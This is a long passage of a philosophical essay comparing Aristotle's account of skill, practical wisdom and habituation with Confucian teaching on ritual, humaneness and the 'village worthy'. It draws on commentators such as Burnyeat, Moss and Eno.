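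Müller (2018), in *Practical and Productive Thinking in Aristotle*, finds a better basis for the distinction in how practical and productive thinking relate to desire. A shoemaker can work out how to make a shoe without considering whether she wants one. She reasons that if there is to be a shoe, the leather must be cut in a certain way. The resulting instructions are equally good for anyone, but they give nobody a reason to make shoes. In practical thinking, a person starts from something she wants and works out how to achieve it, so the thinking can't be separated from her. By this test, dancing belongs with shoemaking, since the steps of a dance are the same for everyone and can't make anybody want to dance.

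### Mistakes on purpose

Aristotle gives a shorter argument a few lines later. In a skill, someone who makes a mistake willingly is preferable to someone who makes it unwillingly, but "in practical wisdom, as in the virtues, he is the reverse". He concludes that practical wisdom is a virtue and not a skill. For example, a man who tells a stranger the wrong time for fun has been dishonest, while a man who does so because he misread a timetable has not.

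Socrates reached the paradox of the *Hippias Minor* by treating justice like running or wrestling, where someone who fails on purpose is better than someone who fails unintentionally. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle finds two mistakes in this argument. One is the assumption that anyone who *can* deceive is a liar. Aristotle says a liar is someone who is ready to tell falsehoods and fond of telling them for their own sake. So Hippias, who could give wrong answers in arithmetic every time, is not a liar unless he likes doing so.

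Aristotle also objects to the example of limping. A man who limps on purpose is better off than one who can't help it, but only because the first man is pretending. If he made himself lame, he would presumably be worse than someone lame by misfortune, and the same holds for character. An actor who plays a swindler is not unjust, but someone who actually swindles people is worse than someone who overcharges them by mistake.

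The point about pretending does not cover all of Socrates' examples. A runner who slows down on purpose is in a sense imitating a slow runner, but a doctor who poisons a patient is not imitating a poisoner. To explain the doctor's case, Aristotle needs his distinction between what people can do and what they are inclined to do. The doctor is able to heal but not inclined to, and only the ability is part of her skill. Some modern philosophers disagree, arguing that a deliberate failure can count against a person's expertise.

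It is also unclear what a deliberate mistake in practical wisdom would be. Suppose a wise woman turns down a well-paid job that everyone tells her to take, because she wants to look after her father. If her reason is good, she has not made a mistake. If she knows her reason is bad and acts on it anyway, it is hard to believe that she was wise. Aristotle's argument can still work, because it requires only that willing errors count against wisdom. If no wise person could make such an error, then making one shows that a person is not wise.

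Just before this argument, Aristotle makes a puzzling remark that literally says there is an *arete* of skill but none of practical wisdom. W. D. Ross translates it as saying that there is "excellence in art" but no excellence in practical wisdom. D. P. Chase's translation, *The Nicomachean Ethics of Aristotle*, takes the remark to be about degrees of excellence. On this reading, one potter can be better than another although both have the skill, but nobody can have practical wisdom and be bad at it, because practical wisdom is already an excellence. Chase's reading is supported by a passage two chapters later, where Aristotle says that people who call the sculptor Phidias wise mean only that he excels in his skill. The remark could also mean that a skill needs a further virtue to ensure that its owner uses it well, while practical wisdom does not. This fits the next sentence, which is about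 willing mistakes. On either reading, the remark is not much of an argument by itself, since someone who thinks virtue is a skill will say that people can be more or less wise, just as they can be better or worse potters.

### Powers that work both ways

In the ninth book of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle explains why skilled people can fail on purpose. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease. Aristotle says this is because a skill involves a rational account of something, and the same account also explains its absence. For example, a surgeon who knows which artery she must not cut also knows that she could kill the patient by cutting it.

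A few chapters later Aristotle argues that when something hot meets something it can heat, it has to heat it. If medicine worked like this, a doctor who met a patient would have to make him well and ill at the same time, which is impossible. So something other than the skill must determine which happens, which Aristotle says is "desire or will". The Greek word translated here as "will" is the one Ross translates as "choice" in the *Ethics*, where choosing an act for its own sake is one of the conditions of virtue. Virtue therefore already includes the choice that has to be added to a skill from outside.

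In the fifth book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle explicitly contrasts knowledge and powers with settled states. He says that the same knowledge or power deals with opposites, but a settled state produces only one of them. Health, for example, makes people walk as the healthy do, never as the sick do. Justice is also a settled state, and it makes people both do and want what is just. This contradicts the first step of the argument in the *Hippias Minor*, that justice is a power or a kind of knowledge.

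But Aristotle thinks medicine produces health by its own nature and disease only incidentally, because we understand disease as the lack of health. Baker finds a stronger statement in Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics*, where producing disease is contrary to the nature of medicine. He distinguishes three uses of the skill. A doctor can use it properly, to heal; for something that is neither health nor disease, such as making a patient more beautiful; or against its nature, to make someone ill. Aristotle also complains in the *Politics* that some people turn every skill into a way of making money. The mercenary surgeon does this, and when he removes a healthy organ and leaves the patient worse, he uses medicine against its nature.

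Medicine is for healing, but it still differs from virtue because a person who has learned it may not aim to heal. Aristotle does say that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, but Baker takes him to mean that she doesn't deliberate about it *as a doctor*. Baker adds that merely having the skill does not imply any intention to heal, or to use the skill at all. Müller puts the difference in terms of explanation. Being a doctor is enough to explain why a woman is curing someone, but we need to know something else about her to explain why she is poisoning someone.

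An opponent can object that people do harm with virtues too. A robber may need courage, and an honest answer may tell a murderer where his victim is hiding. Aristotle would deny that the robber is courageous, since he doesn't face danger because it is a fine thing to do. The opponent may then ask why we can't defend skill in the same way, by refusing to call the poisoner's knowledge medicine. Aristotle can reasonably reply that the poisoner and the healer may have learned the same facts and differ only in how they use them. The robber and the brave soldier differ in what they want and what they think worth the risk, and for Aristotle these are part of courage itself. The honest answer to the murderer is a harder case for Aristotle, because he would have to say that honesty, properly understood, includes knowing when to keep quiet.

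### Forgetting

Aristotle says that practical wisdom must be more than a reasoned state, because a purely reasoned state can be forgotten and practical wisdom cannot. A retired surgeon may forget the steps of an operation she has not done for twenty years, but it would be odd for her to say that she used to be fair to people and has forgotten how. In the first book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle also says that virtuous activities are more lasting than the sciences, and suggests that this is because happy people spend their lives most continuously in virtuous activities.

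Constant practice preserves skills as well. Someone who speaks Greek every day will not forget it, and a surgeon who operates every day will not forget how to operate. So if practical wisdom lasts because life gives us constant practice in it, it differs from surgery only in how often we use it.

Aristotle gives a better explanation in his account of how people lose practical wisdom. He says that pleasure and pain ruin judgements about what to do, but not the belief that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, because a person corrupted by them no longer sees what is worth acting for. So a drunkard may remain a good geometer but stop seeing why he should keep his promises. He has lost this understanding by ceasing to care rather than by forgetting. Ryle later gave much the same explanation of why it sounds odd to say that someone has forgotten the difference between right and wrong.

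McGrath (2019) argues in *Moral Knowledge* that, contrary to Aristotle, people can lose moral knowledge in all the ways they lose other knowledge, including by forgetting it. Dementia seems to support her, since a kind and sensible man may lose his judgement to it without being corrupted by pleasure. Aristotle could answer that the disease has damaged the man's character along with his memory. But if so, the fact that we don't say "I have forgotten how to be fair" shows little about whether wisdom is a kind of knowledge, and this argument from forgetting is his weakest.

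### A narrow idea of skill

The argument from making and the remark that products have their goodness in themselves apply only to crafts such as building and shoemaking, which leave a product. The argument from forgetting applies at most to skills that people stop using. But a dancer can stumble on purpose and a flute-player can deliberately play flat, even though neither leaves a product and both may practise daily. Deliberate mistakes and two-way powers are therefore reasons not to identify virtue with any skill, provided that a skill is only an ability.

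Birondo rejects that condition. He thinks Aristotle's idea of skill was too thin, and that Aristotle's own principles support a richer one. If the good of a flute-player or a doctor lies in performing well, a doctor who makes only half-hearted attempts at routine life-saving surgery lacks expertise in the full sense. Birondo compares her reply that she could do it if she really wanted to with a husband's saying the same about being faithful. He suggests that Aristotle missed this because his audience was well-bred Athenians in a slave economy, who cared about what craftsmen made and not about the spirit in which they worked.

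The historical explanation is speculative, and Aristotle's arguments don't depend on it. He could grant that the half-hearted doctor is a poor doctor and still say that she doesn't lack skill, because she and a devoted colleague may know and be able to do the same things. Dougherty accepts this about skill, but he compares the virtuous person with the good doctor, not the merely skilled one. A good doctor does not botch operations on purpose, and being a good doctor already settles that she will heal rather than poison. Aristotle's arguments don't refute this comparison, and Aristotle himself relies on it when he explains the good of a human being by the good of a flute-player.

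## Aristotle on how people come to act well

Aristotle denies that virtue is a skill, but he thinks people acquire both through practice. He says people become brave by doing brave acts, just as they become lyre-players by playing the lyre. Philosophers call this process habituation, in which repeated action forms a person's character and the feelings and understanding that go with it.

### Good and bad practice

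Aristotle concludes that nobody has the virtues by nature, because we acquire them by practicing them, whereas we had eyesight before we used it. But the virtues can't be contrary to nature either, because nothing can form a habit against its nature. A stone thrown into the air ten thousand times would still fall. Human beings are by nature able to become just, and they do so through practice.

Practice can also make people worse. People become bad lyre-players by playing the lyre badly, and bad builders by building badly for years. Aristotle remarks that otherwise nobody would need a teacher. A recruit who keeps giving way to fear becomes a coward, while one who gets used to standing his ground becomes brave. The mercenary surgeon may have felt uneasy about his first needless operation and nothing by the fiftieth, so the same practice that improved his technique could also have made him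 a worse man.

Habits also reinforce themselves. People become strong by eating well and exerting themselves, and once strong they can exert themselves more. Aristotle says that we likewise become temperate by turning down pleasures, and once temperate we find it easiest to turn them down. This is one reason he thinks the habits of early youth make "all the difference".

Aristotle holds that people become just by doing just acts, but doing just acts seems to require being just already. He answers that an act is just if a just person would do it, regardless of who does it or why. A child who gives back a toy because her father told her to has done a just act, even if she is not yet just. This removes the contradiction, but it does not explain how the acts produce the character, since a child who has returned a hundred toys on her father's orders may have learned only to obey him.

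Aristotle is sure that discussion alone won't make people virtuous. He compares people who philosophise about virtue without practising it to patients who listen attentively to their doctors and do nothing they are told. In *Acquiring Aristotelian Virtue*, Athanassoulis recalls running one-day ethics courses for members of research ethics committees. An extra attendee, "Dr. X", once arrived with a note asking that he be included because patients and colleagues had complained about his behaviour. He sulked through the session, which if anything confirmed his view that ethics was a waste of time.

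### A child learns to share

Suppose Ruth is four and has a bag of cherries, and her cousin has none. Her father tells her to give him half, and she does so in tears. She has done what a generous person would do, but only because her father judged when she should share and how much.

Aristotle would treat the tears as evidence of character, because the pleasure or pain people feel in acting is a sign of it. A man who gladly abstains from a pleasure is temperate, while a man who resents abstaining is not. We do bad things for pleasure and avoid fine ones because of pain, so a good upbringing has to change what a child enjoys and what she minds, as well as what she does. This takes a long time, because the love of pleasure has been with us since infancy and is hard to remove. Giving up cherries hurts Ruth less once she is used to it. She also discovers that eating cherries with her cousin is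 more fun than eating them while he watches, which her father could not have made her feel by telling her.

Practice also changes what Ruth notices. At four she sees the cherries, at six she sees that her cousin has none, and later she notices a shy boy who would like some but has not asked. She also makes mistakes, such as giving away her brother's ball, which is not hers to give, or handing out her whole lunch and going hungry all afternoon. For Aristotle, generosity with money is a mean between giving too little and giving too much, but no formula determines the right amount. In his example, if ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer will not automatically order six, which would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Ruth likewise can't learn generosity as a rule that she should always give away half.

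In *Aristotle on learning to be good*, Burnyeat (1980) explains how practice of this kind could give Ruth knowledge. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because". Someone who has "the that" knows that an act is just or fine, and someone who also has "the because" understands why. We learn which acts are fine through habituation, just as we learn that fire is hot through perception. Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranks the man who knows everything for himself first, the man who takes good advice to heart second, and the man who does neither last. Ruth may believe her father when he says that sharing is fair, just as she believes him when he says that Australia is far away, but on Burnyeat's reading she has not yet learned it for herself. She learns it only when she comes to value sharing because it is fair, and therefore to enjoy it, which takes time and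 practice.

The weak point of this explanation is its appeal to pleasure. If Ruth must already value sharing to enjoy it as a generous person does, her enjoyment can't be what teaches her to value it. Nor do good people enjoy every good act. Aristotle admits that wounds hurt a brave man, and that exercising a virtue is sometimes pleasant only in so far as it achieves its end. He also gives pain a large part in moral education. Near the end of the *Ethics*, he says that most people avoid bad acts because they fear punishment, not because the acts are shameful, while young people of better character respond to shame. When Ruth keeps the last cherry for herself and sees her cousin's face, she may learn more from shame than from any pleasure in giving.

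Burnyeat can answer this objection if enjoyment comes by degrees. Ruth may at first enjoy only the company, then her cousin's delight, and much later the fairness of the arrangement, with each pleasure making the next one possible. But then pleasure in fairness comes late in her education, and her education has to start with something else.

"The because" comes later still. At fifteen, Ruth has a friend who wants to copy her homework. If she simply followed the rule "Share what you have", she would hand it over. But she now understands that sharing is worthwhile because it does people good, and copying won't help her friend pass the exam, so she offers to go through the problems with him. As an adult, she notices that a colleague keeps finding excuses not to come to restaurants. She guesses that he can't afford them and would hate her to pay, so she invites everyone to her flat instead. Aristotle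 would now call her generous, since she sees what would help without being told and does it without having to overcome any reluctance.

Interpreters disagree about how much thinking the early stages involve. Athanassoulis reports that some take habituation to be purely mechanical, while others think that mindless conditioning comes first and understanding later. Athanassoulis prefers a third view, that feeling and reason develop gradually and reinforce each other. Ordinary upbringing seems to support this. Few parents simply order a child to share; they say "he hasn't got any", which gives her a reason and draws her attention to the other child.

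### Doing right against one's wishes

Ruth's brother Daniel had the same upbringing, and as an adult he gives as much as she does to the same people. But he would always rather keep the money, and he has to talk himself into giving it each time. Aristotle calls such a person *enkrates*, or self-controlled (Ross's translation has "continent"). Aristotle mainly has bodily pleasures in mind, but the idea fits Daniel well enough. He says that neither the self-controlled nor the temperate man does anything against reason for the sake of such pleasures, but that the self-controlled man, unlike the temperate man, has bad appetites. The weak-willed man also has bad appetites, but he gives in to them. In the third book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that the weak-willed man acts from appetite and not from choice, while the self-controlled man does the reverse.

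Self-control is more than sticking to decisions. Some people refuse to change their minds because they enjoy winning arguments, and Aristotle thinks they have more in common with the weak-willed than with the self-controlled, since they too are acting for the sake of a pleasure. He also discusses Neoptolemus, a young man in Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*, who lets Odysseus persuade him to tell a lie and then can't go through with it. Neoptolemus abandons his resolution for the sake of a pleasure, but Aristotle does not call him weak-willed, because the pleasure of telling the truth is a noble one.

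Daniel finds giving harder than Ruth does, but whether he deserves more credit for it depends on why. Many people would give him more credit, and Aristotle says that virtue, like skill, is concerned with what is harder. If Daniel is poor, his gifts show great generosity, because anyone in his position would feel the loss. If he is comfortably off and simply grudges the money, the difficulty shows how far he is from being generous. We can admire his effort and still think it would be better if he did not need to make it.

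It is harder to explain why Daniel should lack practical wisdom, as Aristotle thinks he does. He seems to judge as well as Ruth what he ought to give, and he gives it. Coope (2012), in *Why does Aristotle Think that Ethical Virtue is Required for Practical Wisdom?*, argues that a satisfactory explanation must include some fault in his reason, not only in his appetites. She suggests that reason has its own pleasure in fine action, which the self-controlled person fails to feel. Daniel knows that giving is right but does not find it attractive. Coope sees that a problem remains, because someone might take the right pleasure in fine action and still have bad appetites. A former drinker, for example, might be delighted to be sober and still long for a drink every evening, and it is hard to say what he has failed to understand.

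The philosopher John McDowell, as Athanassoulis summarises him, describes the difference another way. For a virtuous person, the reasons for acting well silence all other considerations. When Ruth's friend needs help, the pleasure of keeping her money does not strike her as a reason at all, so she doesn't weigh it against his need. Daniel weighs the two and gets the answer right. If McDowell is correct, Daniel does see the situation less well than his sister, because he treats the pleasure as a reason and she rightly does not.

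### Deliberating about a whole life

For Aristotle, practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about what is good for oneself, with a view to living well in general rather than only in one respect, such as health or strength. His example is the Athenian statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. Thales and Anaxagoras, by contrast, knew things that were "remarkable, admirable, difficult, and divine", but people denied that the two men had practical wisdom after seeing how little they understood their own interests. A surgeon may know exactly how to keep a man of ninety alive for another three months, but he also has to consider how those months would fit into the rest of the patient's life and whether the patient would want to spend them in hospital.

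Deliberating well takes more than reaching the right answer. Aristotle says that a person can work out what he ought to do through a false step in his reasoning, or reason correctly but take too long, and neither is good deliberation. Good deliberation also differs from quick guessing, since people rightly say that one should deliberate slowly and act quickly on the result. Practical wisdom involves commanding what should be done, as well as the judging that Aristotle calls understanding. A man who gives his friends excellent advice about their marriages but ignores it in his own has understanding but not practical wisdom.

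General knowledge is not enough either. Aristotle observes that someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is good for you. A person can go wrong about the general point or the particular case, and in ordinary life the particular case is often harder. Nearly everybody knows that they should help a friend in trouble, but it is easy to miss the trouble when the friend jokes about it. Aristotle calls the ability to see such things a kind of perception, and compares it with seeing that the figure in front of us is a triangle. Someone can offer reasons for helping a friend in trouble, but at some point they must simply see that this friend needs help now.

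Aristotle thinks practical wisdom takes years because it deals partly with particulars, which people come to know only through experience. He notes that young people become excellent geometers and mathematicians, since a clever boy can grasp abstractions at once, while nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. They can repeat truths about how to live, but without conviction. Aristotle advises us to respect what old and experienced people say even when they can't prove it, because "experience has given them an eye". He can't mean that age is enough, since people can also spend years practising badly.

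Experience and good habits usually come together, but Jimenez (2019) argues in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics* that they contribute differently to acting well. Good habits give people the right ends, and experience (*empeiria*) enables them to recognise those ends in actual situations and find ways of achieving them. Her best evidence is Aristotle's comparison of professional soldiers, who have experience of war but lack good habits, with citizens called up to fight, who have good habits but little experience. Aristotle says that the professionals fight better until the danger becomes too great, and then they are the first to run, while the citizens die at their posts. Neither group has full courage. The professionals know which alarms are false but don't think it shameful to run away, and the citizens may die in a position that a better judge of war would already have left.

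### Cleverness and natural virtue

Aristotle considers the objection that someone of good character could do without practical wisdom by taking advice about what to do, just as we want to be healthy but follow a doctor's instructions instead of studying medicine. He replies that practical wisdom would be worth having for itself even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of a part of the soul. He adds that acting well requires both good character and practical wisdom, since "virtue makes us aim at the right mark" and practical wisdom makes us choose the right means. A man who always followed his wise sister's advice might never do anything wrong, but he would not be acting from his own choice in the way a just person does.

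Taking the right means also requires what Aristotle calls cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Cleverness is admirable when the goal is good, but mere cunning when it is bad. The mercenary surgeon is very clever. He knows which patients will not ask for a second opinion and how many operations he can do before the hospital becomes suspicious. He calculates correctly and gets what he wants, but it is a great evil, so Aristotle would not say he has deliberated well.

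Practical wisdom therefore requires cleverness, but is not the same thing. A woman who wants to reconcile two quarrelling friends and always raises the subject at the worst moment has a good aim, but she is not wise. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* emphasizes this requirement. It argues that a wise person's actions express a knowledge of what is fine that only the wise have, so he must be clever enough to carry out his decisions well, as well as good at reaching them. This fits Aristotle's insistence that wisdom is practical, though it means that some kind, thoughtful people are not wise because they are very bad at getting things done.

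Good character develops from what Aristotle calls natural virtue. Some children and some animals are bold or even-tempered from birth. These qualities can do harm without reason to direct them, just as a strong body that moves without sight may fall heavily. A naturally brave boy jumps into a flooded river after a dog, and two people have to risk their lives to rescue him. A naturally kind nurse tells a dying man that he will soon be home, so he puts off making his will. The comparison with a blind body also implies that a stronger natural virtue can be more dangerous, since a timid boy would have stayed on the bank.

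Natural virtue is related to full virtue as cleverness is to practical wisdom. Aristotle therefore thinks Socrates was wrong to say that the virtues simply *are* forms of wisdom, because they also consist partly of desires and feelings, which knowledge doesn't supply. But he agrees with Socrates that nobody can have the virtues without wisdom.

### Whether character or reason supplies the ends

Aristotle's remarks about right marks and right means have led to a long dispute. On the plainest reading, character decides what we aim at and reason only works out how to get it. His remark that doctors don't deliberate about whether to heal illustrates a general claim in the third book, that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". People assume an end, he explains, and work backwards from it until they reach something they can do.

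Moss (2011), in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right*, takes these passages at face value. On her reading, a good upbringing shapes the part of us that feels and desires, so that the right things appear good to us, and we then use practical wisdom to work out how to achieve them. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, defends the more traditional view that we need reason to discern which ends are good.

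The traditional view has some support in the text. Aristotle derives the Greek word for temperance from a phrase meaning that it *preserves* practical wisdom, because pleasure and pain can destroy our judgement of what is worth acting for. The etymology is doubtful, but the remark suggests that judgement about ends belongs to wisdom and that good character protects it. He also says that good deliberation is correctness about "what conduces to the end of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension", but this could mean either that wisdom grasps the end or that it grasps what leads to the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* adds that Aristotle can't think reason has no bearing on our ultimate end, since he argues at length that happiness consists in virtuous activity. It takes his remark about virtue and the goal to concern more specific aims, such as helping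 a friend in need, which good people adopt because their habits and feelings lead them to recognise the opportunity.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, because the Greek phrase that Ross translates as "means" is literally "the things toward the end". Jimenez, whose own view resembles Moss's, takes this phrase to include making an end more specific. For example, Ruth wants to help a friend who is drinking too much, but she has to decide whether helping him means lending him money, refusing to lend it, or telling his wife. She is using reasoning to work out what her goal is, not just to find a way to reach a goal that was already clear.

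The sides still disagree about whether upbringing alone can give someone the right ends. At ten, Ruth plainly cares about fairness, although she couldn't defend it, which favours Moss. But if her father had taught her to share only with children of her own religion, she might have come to love that practice too, and found it just as fine. To see what was wrong with it, she would have to ask why sharing is good and notice that the reason applies to other children too. Character may give people their ends first, but they need reason to discover that their upbringing has given them bad ones.

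### Whether virtue or wisdom comes first

Aristotle says that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, or practically wise without virtue of character. The second claim follows from his view that wickedness deceives people about what is worth pursuing. Together, the two claims seem to imply that a person who lacks both virtue and wisdom can never acquire either, because she would need each one before she could acquire the other.

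According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people develop virtue and practical wisdom together. A low-grade form of virtue appears in childhood, and as children do more of their own thinking, they deliberate better and their emotional responses improve. Learning to read is similar. Children need a vocabulary to follow a story and get much of their vocabulary from stories, but they can start with a few words, an easy book and someone to read to them. Ruth likewise relied on her father's wisdom before she had any of her own.

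This explains how people can acquire both, but a different circle remains. Aristotle defines virtue as a mean that a practically wise person would determine, and he says that only a good person sees the right ends. So we have to know who is wise to tell who is good, and vice versa. Aristotle knows that this kind of answer is unhelpful, because he says that a sick man learns nothing if we tell him to take whatever medicines a doctor would prescribe. He promises a clearer standard at the start of the sixth book, but he never says that he has found one.

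But bad character and bad judgement can also grow together. A boy whose family lives by swindling may start by keeping watch, come to enjoy it, learn to spot a lonely widow across a room, and eventually be able to explain why fools deserve to lose their money. His feelings and thinking fit each other as well as Ruth's do. So even if virtue and wisdom develop side by side, we can't tell from that alone whether he or Ruth had the better education. Aristotle says that the good man is the "norm and measure" in such matters, as a healthy man is the measure of what tastes sweet, but the swindler would also claim to be the measure.

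Aristotle also argues that human beings live well by using reason well, but this is general enough that a clever swindler might accept it. He claims, too, that wicked people are divided against themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks their desire for more and more leaves them dissatisfied and full of self-hatred. This is surely true of some swindlers and false of others. Aristotle may not have been trying to convince the swindler, however. He says that only people with a good upbringing will profit from his lectures, and they already believe that cheating widows is shameful. He can help them see why it is shameful, and where their upbringing went wrong in smaller ways.

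### The unity of the virtues

Aristotle concludes that anyone who has one virtue in the full sense has them all, because full virtue requires practical wisdom, and whoever has practical wisdom has every virtue. Natural virtues, by contrast, can occur separately, as when one child is born bold and another gentle. Sharples, in *The unity of the virtues in Aristotle, in Alexander of Aphrodisias*, calls the connection between the full virtues mutual implication, and distinguishes it from the claim that they are all a single virtue. Courage and generosity can be different qualities even if nobody fully has either without the other.

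For Aristotle, a person can't reliably have one virtue while lacking another, because a single situation can call for several. Suppose a man is generous but cowardly. He gives freely until a neighbour needs shelter from a violent husband, and then he is afraid and convinces himself that it would be wrong to interfere. His cowardice has spoiled his judgement about when to give, so he was never reliably generous. Similarly, a judge who is fair but vain will sooner or later have to choose between a just verdict and a popular one. Because practical wisdom concerns life as a whole, a fault in any part of a person's character can distort it. Skills are different, since a good surgeon need not be a good carpenter.

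The obvious objection is that a person can have courage and lack temperance. The philosopher Peter Geach called the doctrine "odious and preposterous" for this reason. Philippa Foot and Alasdair MacIntyre also rejected it, although they otherwise did much to revive interest in Aristotle's ethics. Aristotle can reply that a bold robber has only natural courage, but this reply doesn't work in every case. A member of a wartime resistance might keep silent under torture to protect his comrades, knowing exactly what he is doing and why it matters, and also be habitually unfaithful to his wife. It seems absurd to say that he is not really brave.

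Another objection comes from Aristotle's own theory. He distinguishes ordinary generosity from magnificence, the virtue of spending large sums well. A poor woman can be generous, but she has no large sums to spend. If people acquire virtues by exercising them, she can't have acquired magnificence, however wise she is. She might spend a fortune well if she inherited one, but that would not make her magnificent already, just as Aristotle would not call a man a lyre-player merely because he would play well if he had a lyre.

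Defenders of the doctrine do better to treat virtue and wisdom as matters of degree. The resistance fighter then has a great deal of courage and some practical wisdom, and his unfaithfulness shows that his wisdom is incomplete. *Perfect* courage would require all the other virtues, because only someone with no faults could be sure of judging every danger rightly. This version is easier to believe but much weaker, because it no longer lets us infer that an honest person must also be brave. We have to find out how far people's good qualities go together by observation, including psychologists' experiments.

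On the strict version of the doctrine, a conscientious surgeon who bullies her family has no virtue in the full sense, and her fairness to her patients is only natural virtue or good training. On the milder version, her fairness is real but has a weakness. If she can't bear being contradicted at home, that weakness is likely to show at work when a junior nurse tells her in front of everyone that a swab is missing.

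## Confucian views of mastery, ritual and humaneness

Confucius (551–479 BC), who taught in China more than a century before Aristotle, put such things as how to bow, dress for a funeral or greet a guest at the centre of a good life. Aristotle says little about them. Confucius was an expert in the ceremonies and manners of the Zhou dynasty, and he taught them to young men who hoped for government posts. He often told his pupils that ability was not enough, but he also thought that nobody could become good without years of skilled practice.

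We know Confucius's teaching mainly from the *Analects*, a collection of about five hundred short passages. Eno's annotated translation, *The Analects of Confucius* (2015), explains that the collection came together over two or three centuries and that modern scholars doubt it preserves Confucius's own words, so "Confucius" below means the teacher the book portrays. He fits his advice to the listener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* cites a passage in which he urges a timid student to act at once on what he has learned, but tells an over-eager one to ask his father and elder brother first. So when Confucius belittles skill, he may be talking to someone too proud of it.

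Confucius's highest term of praise is *ren*, or humaneness, the central virtue of concern for others. *Li*, or ritual, covers the ceremonies and forms of conduct through which people train and express virtue, from state sacrifices to table manners. *Junzi*, or gentleman, originally meant a man of power, but Confucius usually uses it to mean a man of excellent character.

### Able people who are not yet good

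Confucius says that the gentleman "is not a vessel" (2.12). Eno explains that a vessel is fit only for designated uses, as a wine cup is for wine. The commentator Zhu Xi (1130–1200) concluded that a man of complete virtue is not limited to a single talent. Others take the remark to mean that a gentleman is not a tool to be used for whatever purpose its owner chooses. A surgeon who performs any operation the hospital's accountants ask for is a vessel on both readings, while a versatile family doctor who obeys them is a vessel only on the second.

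Zhu Xi can't mean that a gentleman has mastered every craft. When an official admires Confucius for his many skills, Confucius answers that he learned them because he was of humble station when young, and that a gentleman does not have many. Being a vessel isn't shameful either. Confucius calls his disciple Zigong one, and when Zigong asks which kind, Confucius names a precious vessel used in sacrifices. He seems to value useful ability but rank something else above it.

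A nobleman asked Confucius whether three of his disciples were humane (5.8). Confucius said that Zilu could manage the military levies of a state with a thousand war chariots, Ran Qiu could run a city of a thousand households, and Gongxi Hua could receive visitors at court, but that he did not know whether any of them was humane. Eno suspects that the nobleman wanted job references. Confucius's answers are good references, but they don't settle whether the men were humane, because a man can be an excellent administrator for a bad master. When Ran Qiu later collected extra taxes for an already enormously rich family, Confucius disowned him and invited the other disciples to attack him, although Ran Qiu, like the mercenary surgeon, was no less competent than before.

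Confucius also says that if a man had abilities as splendid as those of the Duke of Zhou, a statesman Confucius revered, but was arrogant and stingy, "the rest would not be worth a glance" (8.11). This says that the man's abilities would no longer deserve admiration, but doesn't say that they would disappear. Confucius is judging the man, and could accept that an arrogant minister is still good at diplomacy. Arrogance may also make the minister govern worse, if he stops listening to advice.

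He makes a similar point about horses, saying that people praise a fine horse for its virtue, not its strength (14.33, or 14.35 in some editions). "Virtue" here translates *de*, which Eno takes to cover everything that makes a horse fine, including its temperament and proportions. A horse that bolts at a loud noise is more dangerous if it is powerful. But a gentle horse that can't pull a cart isn't a fine horse, so the comparison doesn't suggest that good character can replace ability.

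Asked to describe a complete man, Confucius combines one man's wisdom, another's freedom from desire, a third's courage and Ran Qiu's skill in the arts, and adds ritual and music. He then lowers the standard, saying that nowadays it is enough if a man thinks of what is right when he sees a profit, risks his life when he sees danger, and keeps to his principles through long hardship. Confucius thus includes the arts in his ideal but treats them as less essential than these moral qualities.

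Confucius is just as severe about ritual, which is itself a skill. He asks, "If a man is not *ren*, what can he do with *li*?" (3.3). He may mean only that ritual does such a man no good, or he may mean that such a man can't really perform it, just as someone who says "sorry" without regret has not really apologised. The stronger reading fits his remark that when he does not take part in a sacrifice, it is as though there were no sacrifice. Slingerland (2001), in *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, translates "not take part" as not being "fully present". If this reading is right, ritual differs from surgery, because a mourner must care in order to mourn properly, whereas the mercenary surgeon can remove a gall bladder without caring.

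### The village worthy

Confucius calls the "village worthies" "thieves of virtue" (17.13). In the *Mencius* (7B37), Wan Zhang asks his teacher Mencius, a fourth-century BC follower of Confucius, why Confucius condemned men whom a whole village calls good. Mencius answers that anyone who wanted to blame them would find nothing to blame. They follow the customs of a corrupt age, they seem loyal and honest, everybody likes them, and they think they are in the right. Mencius says that Confucius hated them as he hated a purple that people might mistake for true vermilion.

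Such people can be called thieves because they take a reputation they haven't earned, but the greater harm is to others. A child who grows up admiring them will conclude that being good means offending nobody, and will have no reason to look for anything better.

A contributor to *What's Wrong With Those Pesky "Village Worthies"?*, an online scholarly discussion, suggests that hypocrisy is only one way to be a village worthy, and that another is to do just enough. A man who does just enough pays his debts, goes to funerals and never asks whether anything more is required, and he may be quite sincere. This description fits the village worthies better, since Mencius says they believe themselves to be right, whereas a hypocrite knows that he is pretending.

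The village worthy's conduct is faultless only by the standards of his village. Suppose the villagers refuse to bury an outcast. He stays at home like everyone else, and nobody blames him, while a humane man would go out and bury the body. The village worthy has failed to act well, but his neighbours can't see it because they accept the same wrong custom. Similarly, a surgeon may follow every protocol and be popular with the staff, yet never ask why an incompetent senior colleague is still operating.

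A more perceptive observer might still notice signs of a man's real character. In the Chinese Text Project's edition, Mencius remarks that a man who loves fame may be able to turn down a state of a thousand chariots, but if he is not really that sort of man, his face will show it over a bowl of rice. Confucius likewise advises looking at what a man feels comfortable with as well as what he does. Neither test is infallible, since a man who does just enough may be as comfortable as a good one.

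### How ritual trains a person

In *Skill and Expertise in Three Schools of Classical Chinese Thought*, Sarkissian lists the six arts of a traditional education as ritual, music, archery, charioteering, calligraphy and mathematics. Ritual was the most important, and it was very demanding. In the tenth book of the *Analects*, Confucius enters the duke's gate with his body drawn in, and carries a jade tally as though it were almost too heavy for him. Eno compares him to a virtuoso performer.

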